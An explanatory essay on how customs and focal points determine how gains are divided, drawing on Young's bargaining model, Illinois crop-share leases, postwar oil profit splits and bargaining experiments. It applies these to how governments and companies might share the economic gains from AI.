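### How a custom can form by accident

In 1993, the economist Peyton Young published a model in which customs form without anyone teaching them. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) describes the general approach. For example, a large number of landlords and tenants might divide harvests. Each season, one landlord and one tenant meet, and each claims a share, as in the $100 problem. Before claiming, each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent claims and works out which claim would have earned the most on average against that sample. They usually make that claim, but occasionally they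 err and make another. The new claims join the record, and the oldest ones drop out.

If tenants happen to have claimed 70 percent, and landlords 30, for as long as the record goes back, every sample contains the same claims, and the best reply is to repeat them. The custom lasts until enough people make errors at about the same time. Over a very long period, the population therefore spends most of its time with the custom that takes the most errors to upset.

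To see which custom that is, suppose claims go up in steps of 10 percentage points and each player looks at 20 past claims. Under the 70–30 custom, a tenant can ask for the usual 70 or retreat to 60. If i of the 20 landlords in the sample mistakenly asked for 40 instead of 30, asking for 70 earns 70(1 − i/20) on average, while asking for 60 earns 60. Three such errors are enough to make the tenant retreat. A landlord would retreat from 30 to 20 only after seeing seven tenants ask for 80. Under a 50–50 custom, either side would retreat only after seeing five errors, so 50–50 is harder to upset than 70–30.

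A player with share x will lower their claim by a small amount d if errors make up more than d/x of the sample. This fraction is smaller when x is larger, so players with larger shares lower their claims more readily. If both sides look at the same number of past claims and value money in the same way, the most durable custom is an equal split. As errors become very rare, the population spends nearly all its time at that split.

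If tenants look at s past claims and landlords at r, the two sides are equally hard to dislodge when the tenants' share x satisfies s/x = r/(1 − x), or x = s/(s + r). If tenants see 20 claims and landlords see 10, tenants would get two-thirds of the harvest in the long run. People who look at only a few cases are more easily misled by a run of unusual ones. If players also differ in their attitudes to risk, the long-run division in the model maximises u(x)ˢv(1 − x)ʳ, where u and v are the values the two sides place on their shares. This is a weighted version of John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, and a side gets less the more cautious it is.

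Other economists have tested how much this result depends on Young's assumptions. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some players anticipate the other side's reply instead of just responding to past claims. Those players can gain an advantage, but Nash's solution still holds if everyone is equally well informed. In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) assumed that people depart from custom only to try divisions that would suit them better, and found that this can change which division lasts. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) assumed random errors and found that learning from precedent tends to favour efficient contracts that give both sides a middling payoff.

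The long run may take too long to matter in practice. Young describes a 2014 experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six buyers divided 17 units with a computerised seller that mostly followed the rules of the model. In 11 of 13 trials, nearly all the buyers came to make the same claim, after 33 rounds on average. However, that claim ranged from 9 to 14 units across trials, and after 50 rounds a group's custom was still largely a matter of chance. Buyers also claimed about 10 percent more when each could learn from four others than when most could learn from only one, as the model predicts.

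### Crop shares in Illinois

Farm leases are a good place to look for customs like these. Under a crop-share lease, a tenant works someone else's land and pays with part of the harvest. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) analysed 935 such leases from a 1995 survey of Illinois farmers. The parties could have chosen any percentage, but over 90 percent of the leases gave the tenant either half or two-thirds of the crop.

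In the north of the state, 94.8 percent of leases gave the tenant half. In the south, 53.5 percent gave the tenant two-thirds, 31 percent gave three-fifths, and only 14 percent gave half. The soil is poorer in the south, so tenants there need a larger share to earn a similar income. But soil varies greatly within each region too, and the best farms in a county may be nearly twice as productive as the worst. With a half share, a tenant earns $50 an acre on land that yields $100, but $30 for the same work on land that yields $60. Owners of the better land could presumably offer a smaller share and still find tenants, yet hardly any do.

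Young and Burke looked for hidden adjustments that might make up for the identical shares but found none. Their companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000), reports that landlords and tenants in each region also divide the cost of seed, fertiliser and equipment in much the same way. Better tenants don't seem to move to the better land, since output doesn't rise with soil quality any faster than it would under standard farming methods. Wages can't explain the difference between the regions, because they are lower in the south, where tenants get a larger share even on soil of the same quality.

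To explain the pattern, Young and Burke simulated a state with 100 farms in the north and 100 in the south. Landlords cared about their income and about doing the same as their neighbours, and tenants refused any lease that paid them less than 32 an acre. When the landlords ignored their neighbours, tenants got about 40 percent on the best soil, 50 percent on medium soil and 60 percent on the worst. When the landlords cared somewhat about their neighbours, 50 percent became the custom in the north and 60 percent in the south.

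Making the landlords care even more about matching their neighbours didn't merge the two customs. A tenant with half the crop on the poorest southern soil would have earned only 30 an acre and would have refused the lease. Northern landlords could have adopted the southern custom, but all of them would have lost income, and only those near the border would have matched more of their neighbours.

The survey recorded only each farm's county, so Young and Burke couldn't check whether landlords copy their neighbours. But the uniformity of shares within each region suggests a local custom. People elsewhere also like simple fractions. In West Bengal in the 1970s, the tenant's share was half in about two-thirds of leases. That preference alone wouldn't explain the uniformity in Illinois, because farmers with rich soil and those with poor soil in the same county could have used different simple fractions.

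### Half the profits from oil

After the Second World War, oil companies and governments in several countries agreed to split profits 50–50, though the countries had little else in common as oil producers. Before the war, companies had usually paid a royalty, such as a fixed sum per ton, and kept most of the profit. In 1943 Venezuela passed a law meant to give the state about as much as the companies kept. The state's receipts sometimes fell short, so in November 1948 it added a tax to close the gap. Suppose a company made $100, paid $40 in royalties and ordinary taxes, and kept $60. The new tax took half of the $20 difference, leaving each side with $50. The army overthrew the government later that month but kept the tax.

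Cheap and lightly taxed oil from the Middle East competed with Venezuela's, so Venezuelan officials wanted governments there to demand half the profits too. In 1949, they sent a delegation to the region with documents in Arabic. Aramco, which had four American owners, ran the Saudi concession. One of the owners, Standard Oil of New Jersey, was already paying half in Venezuela, so it could not easily argue that the split was unworkable. Aramco accepted a 50–50 split in December 1950. Kuwait and Iraq had similar terms by early 1952, even though a barrel cost far less to produce in the Gulf than in Venezuela and the companies' profits were correspondingly larger.

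Half was an obvious figure, but American tax law also helped the rule to spread. Aramco could subtract the income tax it paid to Saudi Arabia from the tax it owed in the United States. Its payments to Saudi Arabia rose from about $66 million in 1950 to $110 million in 1951, while its American tax bill fell from about $50 million to $6 million. The US Treasury therefore bore most of the cost, and officials in Washington accepted this partly because they wanted a stable ally.

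The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had offered Iran less generous terms in 1949, and the Saudi agreement made those terms very hard to defend in Tehran. Iran nationalised the company's operations in 1951. When a group of foreign companies took over production in 1954, they agreed to pay half.

Newcomers began to offer more in 1957. ENI, Italy's state oil company, formed an equal partnership with Iran's national oil company. Iran took half the partnership's profits in tax and its national company got half of the rest, so Iran received 75 percent while ENI could still describe itself as an equal partner. The older companies in the Gulf stayed at 50 percent, but they calculated taxes from official "posted" prices. They stopped cutting these prices after 1960 even as market prices fell, so the governments' real share rose above half.

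The official figure changed in 1970. Libya's new military government ordered production cuts at Occidental Petroleum, an American company that had few other sources of oil abroad, and Occidental agreed to a tax rate of 58 percent. Other companies in Libya soon conceded similar increases, and in February 1971 the companies in the Gulf accepted 55 percent. That figure didn't last, much as Schelling would have expected once the companies had retreated from 50. Governments next demanded part-ownership, starting at 25 percent and rising to 51. By 1980, Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of their main oil operations.

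The old rule probably fell mainly because oil was becoming scarcer by 1970 and the governments' bargaining position had improved. But their position had been improving for years before the official rate moved, and then the rate changed in several countries within months. Young describes long periods of stability broken by sudden shifts as typical of social norms.

### Three precedents for the gains from AI

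American politicians and companies debating AI have already drawn on several precedents, including ones from Alaska, Norway and the chipmaker Intel.

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its income from oil. Since 1982, the state has paid every eligible resident, including children, the same yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The legislature originally planned to pay $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so a newcomer would have received $50 and a resident of 21 years $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, and the legislature made the dividend equal.

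Like Alaska's oil money, the gains from AI could be a windfall that most people did little to produce, which makes it hard to argue that some of them should get more than others. But Alaska owned the land under its largest oilfield and could charge companies for the oil, whereas governments don't own the leading AI models. Agreeing on equal dividends also doesn't settle how much to pay out. Alaska had a formula, but since 2016 its politicians have decided the amount each year.

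Norway takes a much larger share of its oil income and pays no dividend to individuals. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns part of many oilfields, and puts its net oil income into a fund that invests abroad. The fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025. Under Norway's fiscal guideline, the government spends about 3 percent of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation.

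A fund like Norway's could turn a boom in AI profits into a lasting income for the public. However, Norway saves because its oil will run out, while AI may go on producing gains indefinitely. Norway's 78 percent tax on oil profits could also be harder to sustain for AI, because companies can't move an oilfield abroad but could move some of their AI work.

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for new shares, using grants it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out. In some ways this is the closest precedent for a public stake in an AI company, because it involves the same government, a related industry and ordinary shares. But Intel was struggling and needed the money, while the leading AI companies have raised huge sums from private investors. Buying 9.9 percent of OpenAI at its reported November valuation would cost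 the government about $124 billion, though the AI companies that have offered shares are talking about giving them away.

The 9.9 percent figure has not become standard either. Trump announced the Intel stake as 10 percent. In the same year, his administration agreed to take about 15 percent of the rare-earths producer MP Materials and 5 percent of the mining company Lithium Americas.

Suppose the United States held $100 billion of AI shares and earned 3 percent a year from them. If it paid out all the earnings the way Alaska pays its dividend, about 340 million people would get roughly $9 each. If it followed Norway, the $3 billion would go into the federal budget. The Intel deal gives the public a stake but contains no rule for sharing the returns among citizens. A government could buy shares as the United States did from Intel, save them as Norway does and pay dividends as Alaska does.

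All three arrangements also divide money within a single country. Governments that want a precedent for sharing the gains between countries might instead use the tables that set members' contributions to the United Nations and their quotas at the International Monetary Fund.

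## What conflict of interest, talk and the size of the gains do to a focal point

Governments that had to choose between the UN's table and the IMF's would disagree, because a country that does well under one may do badly under the other. Schelling thought people in this position could still settle on the more obvious rule, and his informal experiments with coins and letters supported him. But later experimenters, who paid their players, found that even a slight conflict of interest can stop people from using an obvious answer. How much harm the conflict does depends a good deal on how people see the choice and whether they can talk.

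### Ten cents

The main challenge to Schelling comes from the experiments in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose X or Y, and they won money only if they chose the same letter. When a match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so two random players would match 64 percent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). In the other games, one player got the larger prize if they matched on X, and the other got it if they matched on Y. Isoni and colleagues give these results:

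| Prizes for a match | Players choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

Adding ten cents to one prize cut the average player's expected winnings from about $3.20 to $1.92. If the players had tossed coins instead, they would have matched half the time and won more on average.

The 38 percent is so low because most players on both sides chose the option that gave the other player the larger prize. The figures in the table imply that only about 27 percent of the players who stood to get $5.10 from X chose it, against about 77 percent of those who stood to get $5. When the larger prize was $6, most players chose the option that gave it to them, and the corresponding percentages were 61 and 33.

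### Who is nearer

The letters X and Y don't suggest that anyone should get more. In real bargaining, people often have a visible connection to part of what they are dividing, such as living on the land or having found the money. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) built such a connection into a game they called the bargaining table. It came before the disc game in which players lose nothing by claiming everything, and its rules were harsher.

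The players again claim discs on a grid between their bases, but if both claim any of the same discs, neither earns anything. When there are only two discs, each player in effect chooses one, because claiming neither earns nothing and claiming both is rarely wise. In some games one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the disc nearer their own base. In others, both discs lay midway between the bases.

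Isoni and colleagues measured efficiency, the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the total value on the table:

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs midway | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 (not significant) |

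Distance still helped players when one would get £6 and the other £5, but it was nearly useless when one would get £10 and the other £1.

The game's equilibria suggest one reason for this. Call the larger disc L and the smaller one S. If the players have nothing to tell them apart, the equilibrium that treats them alike has each claim the larger disc with probability L/(L + S), and each earns LS/(L + S) on average. A player who gets the smaller disc for certain earns S. The loser's gain from following the cue is therefore

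S − LS/(L + S) = S²/(L + S),

while the winner gains L²/(L + S). With discs worth £6 and £5, following the cue is worth £2.27 to the loser. With £8 and £3 it is worth 82 pence, and with £10 and £1 only 9 pence, although the winner then gains more than £9. The loser always has some reason to go along, as Schelling argued, but may have so little that annoyance, or a small hope that the other player will back down, outweighs it.

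With prizes of 6 and 5, players matched 46 percent of the time using letters and earned 65 percent of the total using distance. Distance was also the stronger cue when there was no conflict of interest, at 84 percent against 64 percent for letters. Making the prizes unequal lowered the figure by about 20 percentage points in both experiments, so the better result with distance does not show that conflict matters less when people think they are bargaining.

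Distance also helped when there were four or eight discs on the table. Players could then be cautious by claiming the discs beside their own base and leaving those near the middle. They treated a cluster of discs as a single unit, so they did not have to guess how the other player would divide it. When the whole value could not be split equally, the distance cue still raised efficiency, and the player it favoured earned more.

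Some of the gains from AI will also have a location, such as a company's head office or its data centres. A government that taxed only the AI activity on its own territory would be acting like a player who claims only the nearest discs. Other governments could easily predict that claim, even if most of the value lay near one or two countries.

### Cues that single out a player

Some cues work despite a large conflict of interest. In a 1993 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and his colleagues, one player got 600 points and the other 200 if they matched. The experimenters called the players Row and Column. Isoni and colleagues report how often the pairs reached the outcome that Row preferred:

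| What changed | Pairs reaching Row's preferred outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Row chose first, but Column couldn't see the choice | 62% |
| Row could instead take 100 points and not play | 63% |
| Row could send Column a message that didn't bind Row to anything | 96% |

Each of these details made Row more prominent, and both players apparently took that as a reason for Row to get more. They did so even though moving first changes nothing if nobody sees the move, and no sensible Row would take 100 points when even giving way yields 200. Isoni and colleagues suggest that cues attached to players may work better than cues attached to options because they directly identify who should get the larger share, but they leave the question open.

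Companies and governments also make decisions in groups. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had pairs of people play some of the same letter and disc games against other pairs. The pairs chose the obvious answer more often than individuals did, especially when the prizes differed only slightly. Schelling's examples often involved committees and teams, so experiments on lone students may somewhat understate the strength of focal points.

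### Inequality without a conflict

In all these games, any match leaves one player with less than the other. Players might fail to match because they dislike this inequality, or because each prefers a different match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated the two explanations in *The pizza night game*. A husband and wife have to meet for dinner without communicating. In the usual story, she prefers pizza and he prefers curry. In the new game, they choose between two pizza restaurants, and she will enjoy the meal more than he does at either one.

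| | If they meet at the first place | If they meet at the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza or curry | She gets more | He gets more |
| Two pizza restaurants | She gets more | She gets more |

Players agreed more often in the second kind of game, even when one of them would get 17 and the other 4. The researchers concluded that conflict of interest is the main barrier to coordination and that inequality does not stop players from using labels. They added in a later survey that agreements were still somewhat rarer than in games with equal prizes, so inequality may hinder coordination a little.

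Very unequal shares of the AI gains might therefore be easier to settle than they look, provided the choice between rules doesn't change who comes out ahead. If two countries will get 80 and 20 percent of a fund under either of two ways of running it, they can pick the more familiar one. If one arrangement gives the first country 55 percent and the other gives it 45, they have much more reason to disagree, although both divisions are far more equal.

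### When nobody knows what the others would get

Players in these experiments can see exactly what each outcome pays everyone, but governments and companies can't. People might rely more on an obvious rule if they were unsure whether their interests conflicted. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on 118 students and found little support for it.

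The discs could now be worth different amounts to different players. In some games, each player valued one disc at £10 and the other at £11, and in others at £5 and £16. The two players might want the same disc or different ones. With one disc near each player, they coordinated at these rates:

| What the players knew | £10 and £11 | £5 and £16 |
|---|---|---|
| That they both wanted the same disc | 58% | 52% |
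| Only which disc they wanted themselves | 52% | 51% |
| That the discs differed in value, but not which was worth more to whom | 64% | 62% |

When both discs were worth £10 to both players, the rate was 80 percent.

Players who knew only their own values did no better than players who knew they were in conflict. Knowing their own values didn't help them coordinate, but in the £5 and £16 games, 82 percent of those who claimed a single disc still took the one worth £16 to them. If both players do this, they want the same disc half the time, so each earns £8 on average. Each would average £10.50 if both took their own nearer disc, because they would never clash.

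Neither disc looked better to either player in the last row of the table, so the players should have treated the game like the one with equal prizes, but they coordinated less often. Isoni and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of a conflict may have made players feel less like a team, or that the extra rules may have confused them. Either could happen to governments choosing a rule before anyone knows which countries will gain most from AI.

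An obvious rule can also keep players from coordinating on a better one. In one game, both players knew that each would get £11 by taking the far disc and £10 by taking the near one, so their interests did not conflict. With both discs midway between the bases, players coordinated 66 percent of the time. The distance cue reduced this to 56 percent, because some players took the near disc and others took the more valuable one. When the values were £5 and £16, the cue did not clearly reduce coordination.

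### Playing for more money

People might think harder about an obvious answer when they have more to lose by missing it. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) asked 288 students to choose a piece of paper marked A or B. Each student played once, and a pair won money only if both chose the same letter.

| Stakes | Prizes in the equal game | Expected matches | Prizes in the unequal game | Expected matches |
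|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £0.50 each | 74.6% | £0.50 and £0.60 | 49.7% |
| Medium | £5 each | 71.6% | £5 and £6 | 50.0% |
| High | £15 each | 95.8% | £15 and £18 | 49.7% |

With equal prizes of £15, 47 of the 48 players chose A. With unequal prizes, players did no better than if they had tossed coins, even when the stakes were raised thirtyfold. Only 48 people played each version and nobody could win more than £18, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave with far larger sums at stake. But it doesn't support the idea that parties with a conflict of interest will settle on the obvious answer once enough money depends on it.

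Parravano and Poulsen multiplied all the prizes by the same number, so the ratio between them stayed at 6 to 5. They didn't try prizes of £15 and £16, which would have raised the stakes without widening the gap. In the level-k account, those prizes wouldn't help either, because a smaller ratio can only change which players give way, and the players would still match at most half the time.

Coordination may also depend on whether people think they are sharing a gain or a loss. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, found that players were worse at coordinating on a focal point when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses, especially when the stakes were high. Shareholders could see a public stake in an AI company as losing part of what they own, while the public could see it as sharing in a gain.

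### Schelling's midnight bell

Schelling argued that a focal point matters even when people can talk instead of guessing what the others will do. He reasoned backwards from a deadline.

Suppose two people can bargain freely until a bell rings at midnight, and neither has any advantage in making or answering offers. Just before the bell, each has time to make one last claim but not to see the other's and reply, so they are in a tacit bargaining game. Suppose both know that an obvious rule would give one of them £6 and the other £5 in this game. The person who expects £6 can get it by refusing every offer until midnight, so they have no reason to accept less earlier. The other person knows this and can do no better than £5, so the two may as well agree to that split at the start of the evening.

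The midnight bell fixes the division only if the players are nearly certain to coordinate when it rings. In the silent version of the game with £6 and £5 discs, between 76 and 78 percent of players claimed the near disc. If the players in our example did the same, the favoured player would earn about £3.80 on average by waiting for the bell, and the other about £3.30. Both would then do better by agreeing early on either division, even the one that gives the favoured player only £5.

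A fixed deadline is also unusual. A legislature may have to vote before its session ends, and a company may want to settle a public stake before it sells shares on the stock market. But politicians can extend a session, companies can postpone a sale, and both can keep talking until the deadline.

### Ninety seconds of bargaining

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested Schelling's argument by letting players negotiate over the discs for 90 seconds. Each player could claim or release a disc with a click, and both saw all the claims as they changed. Players ticked a box to accept the current claims, and the deal was final when both had ticked. Otherwise, their claims at the end of the 90 seconds counted. The 312 students each played 18 games.

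Talking helped enormously, even though players could do it only by clicking. The table compares efficiency in these games with efficiency in the earlier silent ones:

| Values of the two discs | Silent, no cue | Silent, with cue | Bargaining, no cue | Bargaining, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 and £5 | 49% | 65% | 97% | 97% |
| £8 and £3 | 46% | 51% | 79% | 76% |

Once players could bargain, the cue no longer made them more likely to agree. Pairs were still more likely to end with nothing when the conflict of interest was large. Between 2 and 4 percent did so when the discs were worth £6 and £5, compared with 19 to 24 percent when they were worth £8 and £3.

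The cue had some influence on who got more. With discs worth £6 and £5, the player nearer the £6 disc got it in 100 of the 151 agreements. With discs worth £8 and £3, the player nearer the £8 disc got it in 64 of 116, which is not clearly different from chance.

The players' first concern was to claim all the money. With discs worth £4, £3 and £4, they could have taken £4 each and left the £3 disc unclaimed. When all three discs lay midway between the bases, only 6 of 84 pairs did that, while 66 split the whole £11 into £7 and £4. With three £5 discs, most pairs likewise chose £10 and £5 over £5 each, even when the layout suggested leaving the middle disc unclaimed.

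Equality came second, after efficiency. In one game, two discs worth £2 and £1 lay near one player and two worth £4 each lay near the other, so the cue suggested a split of £3 and £8. None of the 72 pairs chose it. Nearly all the pairs that agreed chose £5 and £6, the most even way to divide the whole amount, with the £6 going slightly more often to the player near the more valuable discs. Labels came third, helping to decide only who got the extra pound after efficiency and equality had determined the rest of the split.

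This is a weaker role than Schelling gave them, and the timing of the agreements also counts against his argument. Many pairs settled in the first 30 seconds. In the other pairs, both players usually demanded the larger share for the next 50 seconds, and then one backed down in the last few. If the midnight bell explained the cue's effect, the favoured player should have held out successfully at the end. But the cue mainly affected the early agreements. In 14 comparisons where it favoured one player, the difference in earnings was statistically significant in eight among early agreements and in only one among longer games. Isoni and colleagues suspect that cues work mainly on people who don't much like to fight. In games without a cue, players gained about 19 pence for each extra £1 they claimed in the first five seconds, mostly because some of their partners gave in early.

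The experiment is a fairly hard test of whether labels influence bargaining. Players could not explain why the near discs should be theirs, whereas Roth's players could argue over their lottery tickets, and the layout gave them no moral claim. A negotiator can cite a precedent or a contribution to support a claim. Still, if governments bargain openly over the AI gains, they will probably be reluctant to leave money unclaimed or accept a very uneven split just because one rule is better known.

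### A thousandfold gain

If AI makes everyone much richer, the parties may care less about who gets the larger share. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" describes futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. Economists call this logarithmic utility. If wealth changes from w₀ to w₁, utility changes by ln(w₁/w₀).

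Take two parties who each start with half of everything. If the total grows 1,000-fold and they split it equally, each ends up with 1,000 times as much as before, and ln 1,000 is 6.91. If one party takes 90 percent of the new total, it has 1,800 times its original wealth and the other has 200 times. The same calculation for a total that grows by only half gives very different results:

| Growth of the total | Split | Change in utility, larger share | Change in utility, smaller share |
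|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 50–50 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1,000-fold | 90–10 | 7.50 | 5.30 |
| By half | 50–50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| By half | 90–10 | 0.99 | −1.20 |

Taking 90 percent instead of 50 adds 0.59 to a party's utility in both cases, because ln(0.9/0.5) doesn't depend on the total. But the party risks more by trying when the total grows more. Suppose a failed attempt leaves both parties where they started. When the total grows by half, trying for 90 percent is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 59 percent. When the total grows 1,000-fold, an 8 percent chance of failure is enough to make the equal split better. Drexler adds that a serious conflict could destroy much of what the parties already have, which would make greed even less attractive.

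But vast growth also makes a party more willing to accept a bad deal. If two parties start with equal shares and the total grows by half, each needs at least a third of the new total to avoid ending up poorer, so both will accept only splits between 33–67 and 67–33. If the total grows 1,000-fold, a party is better off with anything above 0.05 percent. Growth makes many more divisions acceptable. Drexler expects the parties to worry less about competing ideas of fairness, but they would still need some way to settle on one division.

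We can compare the remaining conflict with the conflicts in the experiments, though only as an analogy. Suppose the parties must choose between two rules, each giving 90 percent to a different party. The shares are 9 to 1 in money, close to the £10 and £1 discs, for which the cue hardly helped. After 1,000-fold growth, the shares in utility are 7.50 to 5.30, or about 1.4 to 1, which lies between the £6 and £5 discs and the £8 and £3 discs. If the rules gave 60 percent to one party and 40 to the other, the utility ratio would be 3.2 to 1 when the total grew by half but only 1.06 to 1 when it grew 1,000-fold.

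This looks encouraging for focal points, but the students played for pounds, and nobody knows whether they would respond the same way to ratios of utility. In the game with letters, a ratio of 1.02 to 1 was enough to ruin coordination. Parravano and Poulsen's finding that higher stakes don't help isn't a good test of Drexler's argument either, because under logarithmic utility, multiplying everyone's wealth adds the same amount to each party's utility. That is more like raising prizes of £5 and £6 to £15 and £16, which they didn't try.

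### Does the conflict really shrink?

Much depends on the choice of utility function. The table below shows how large a risk of failure a party would accept in order to take 90 percent instead of 50, if the total grows 1,000-fold and a failure leaves both parties where they started:

| Utility of wealth w | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| w (every dollar is worth the same) | 44% |
| ln w (every doubling is worth the same) | 8% |
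| −1/w (utility levels off) | 0.04% |

Drexler acknowledges the problem and thinks logarithmic utility is, if anything, too pessimistic. Someone living on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. Some desires can also be fully satisfied, and many people can use the same piece of information at once. These are good points about personal consumption, but they apply less well to a company whose investors want as much money as possible, or to a government whose ambitions grow with its budget.

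The argument also requires the parties to foresee the growth and settle the division in one go, as Drexler points out. Ten successive doublings produce slightly more than 1,000-fold growth. If two equal parties fight over each doubling separately, trying for 90 percent is worthwhile at a risk of up to 46 percent each time. Agreeing on a percentage of a company's shares comes closer to a single decision than bargaining each year over a budget or a dividend, because the shares cover future growth as well as present profits.

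Many people care about being richer than others, and growth can't give everyone a higher rank. Suppose that a party's utility is the logarithm of its own wealth plus the logarithm of its wealth relative to the other's. After 1,000-fold growth, the equal split is still worth 6.91 to each. The 90–10 split is worth 9.69 to one and 3.10 to the other, because the relative term adds ln 9, about 2.20, for one party and subtracts it for the other. The ratio between these two payoffs rises from 1.4 to 3.1, and a party would accept up to a 29 percent chance of failure to get the larger share instead of an equal one. Drexler replies that growth reduces this problem to some degree, because even people far down the ranking could live very well. But they would still have reasons to want to move up.

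Power is a harder objection, and Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". A country with 10 percent of a much larger total might be 200 times richer than before and still be unable to defend itself against a country with nine times its resources. If the stronger country could later take the rest, the weaker one could not count on its gain of 5.30 and would have good reason to fight over shares now. Drexler answers that countries can make defence strong enough that unequal resources do not threaten anyone's security. He gives no detailed case for this and says it needs further investigation.

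## How parties promote the rule that favours them

A party that wants power or rank will care which division rule the others find obvious, no matter how rich everyone becomes. It can also influence which rule that is, because salience depends on how people describe a problem and what they know about it, and the parties supply most of the descriptions and much of the information.

Schelling thought negotiators might do much of their skilled work before the talks begin. If people tend to settle on the conspicuous outcome, a good argument during the talks may come too late. A negotiator does better to set up the problem in advance so that the conspicuous outcome favours their side.

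### Names, figures and noise

According to Schelling, when a committee has to share out the cost of an international project, it matters whether its instructions call the payments "dues" or "taxes". He didn't explain why, but members of a club usually pay the same dues, whereas people expect taxes to rise with income.

The statistics that the committee's staff prepare also matter. Suppose two countries must share a bill of $100 million, and the first has 80 percent of their combined national income but 25 percent of their combined trade surplus. The first country would pay $80 million if they split the bill by income and $25 million if they split it by trade surplus. If the staff circulate only the trade figures, they make splitting by trade surplus easier to propose without having to argue for it. The second country can ask for the income figures, but then it must explain why they are relevant.

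Delegates can make a precedent prominent just by having taken part in an earlier negotiation. Putting two issues on the same agenda also draws attention to what they have in common.

A party that can't make its own rule obvious can still try to obscure the other side's. In a footnote, Schelling suggested finding several definitions for every term and adding "noise". He had seen this work in his tax problem, where extra facts about the two households led most people to switch back from proportional shares to an even split. The switch saved the richer person $2.50 and cost the poorer one the same amount.

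Confusion helps whoever does best under the arrangement that people fall back on. When one side already holds the disputed asset, as shareholders do with a company, confusion mostly helps that side, because it can keep the asset until the others unite behind a specific alternative.

### Making the first suggestion

In another of Schelling's games, two players win money if they pick the same one of five letters. Each letter pays them different amounts, and neither knows the other's prizes. One player proposes R, which pays that player $5 and the partner $2. Before the partner can answer, the organiser forbids any more talk.

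Eight of nine partners chose R, although three of the other letters would have paid them more. Only five of the eight proposers stuck to their own suggestion. A random proposer and partner would have matched on R about 56 percent of the time, whereas two people picking letters at random would match 20 percent of the time. Schelling argued that a partner who rejected R had no other letter to put in its place. L would have paid the partner $5, but the proposer had no way of knowing that.

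A party can even benefit from being unable to hear a reply. Schelling imagined two separated parachutists, one of whom has a radio that can send messages but not receive them. That parachutist announces a position and waits there, so the partner has to do all the walking. He also tried a version in which only one player knew where the other was. Nearly all the players who knew walked the whole way, while most of the others stayed where they were.

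These advantages depend on the other side being unable to make its own suggestion. In politics, a rival can usually make one at a press conference the same afternoon.

### A mediator and a lost $16

A suggestion can also come from someone with no stake in the outcome. In Schelling's lost-money problem, one person loses $16 and another finds it. Under house rules, neither can keep any of it until they agree on a reward. The owner offers $2 and the finder demands half. After an argument, each has to write down a claim, and the house will take everything if the claims add up to more than $16.

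Then a respected mediator arrives. He tells the owner that a two-to-one split seems reasonable, perhaps rounded to $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and that he will suggest the same to the finder. He does so, mentions that the owner has heard the suggestion too, and leaves. All eight people who played the owner and all seven who played the finder followed his advice.

The mediator had no authority and gave almost no reasons. His suggestion was useful because each player had heard it and knew that the other had too. If he had mentioned $5 only to the finder, the finder would have had no reason to expect the owner to claim $11.

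But the problem is a flawed test of the mediator's influence, because the $5 reward is also exactly halfway between the owner's $2 and the finder's $8, and bargainers often split the difference without a mediator. A suggestion of $4 or $7 would have shown more clearly whether people will accept any reasonable figure a mediator suggests.

Schelling believed that real mediators often have this power, and that people accept their proposals with a kind of resignation. He said much the same about official fact-finding reports, which influence a dispute less through their facts than by supplying a definite proposal where there was none. If he was right, each side has good reason to care who mediates and who writes the report.

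### When promotion pays

*On the Strategic Use of Focal Points in Bargaining Situations* (Janssen, 2006) connects such tactics with how the players perceive the game. Changing those perceptions is worthwhile only in some cases, as a small example shows.

Two parties divide $100 by writing down claims, as in Schelling's original problem. One rule gives them $50 each. A second rule gives the first party $75 and the other $25. Let p be the probability that the other party will claim only $25, and suppose that otherwise it will claim $50. By claiming $75, the first party earns 75p on average. By claiming $50, it earns $50 for certain. The larger claim is better only if

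75p > 50, or p > 2/3.

If a campaign raises p from 20 to 60 percent, the first party should still claim half, so it gains nothing from the campaign. A further rise to 70 percent makes the larger claim worthwhile. The opponent only has to create enough doubt to keep p below two-thirds, which can take little effort because it doesn't have to convince anyone that equal shares are right.

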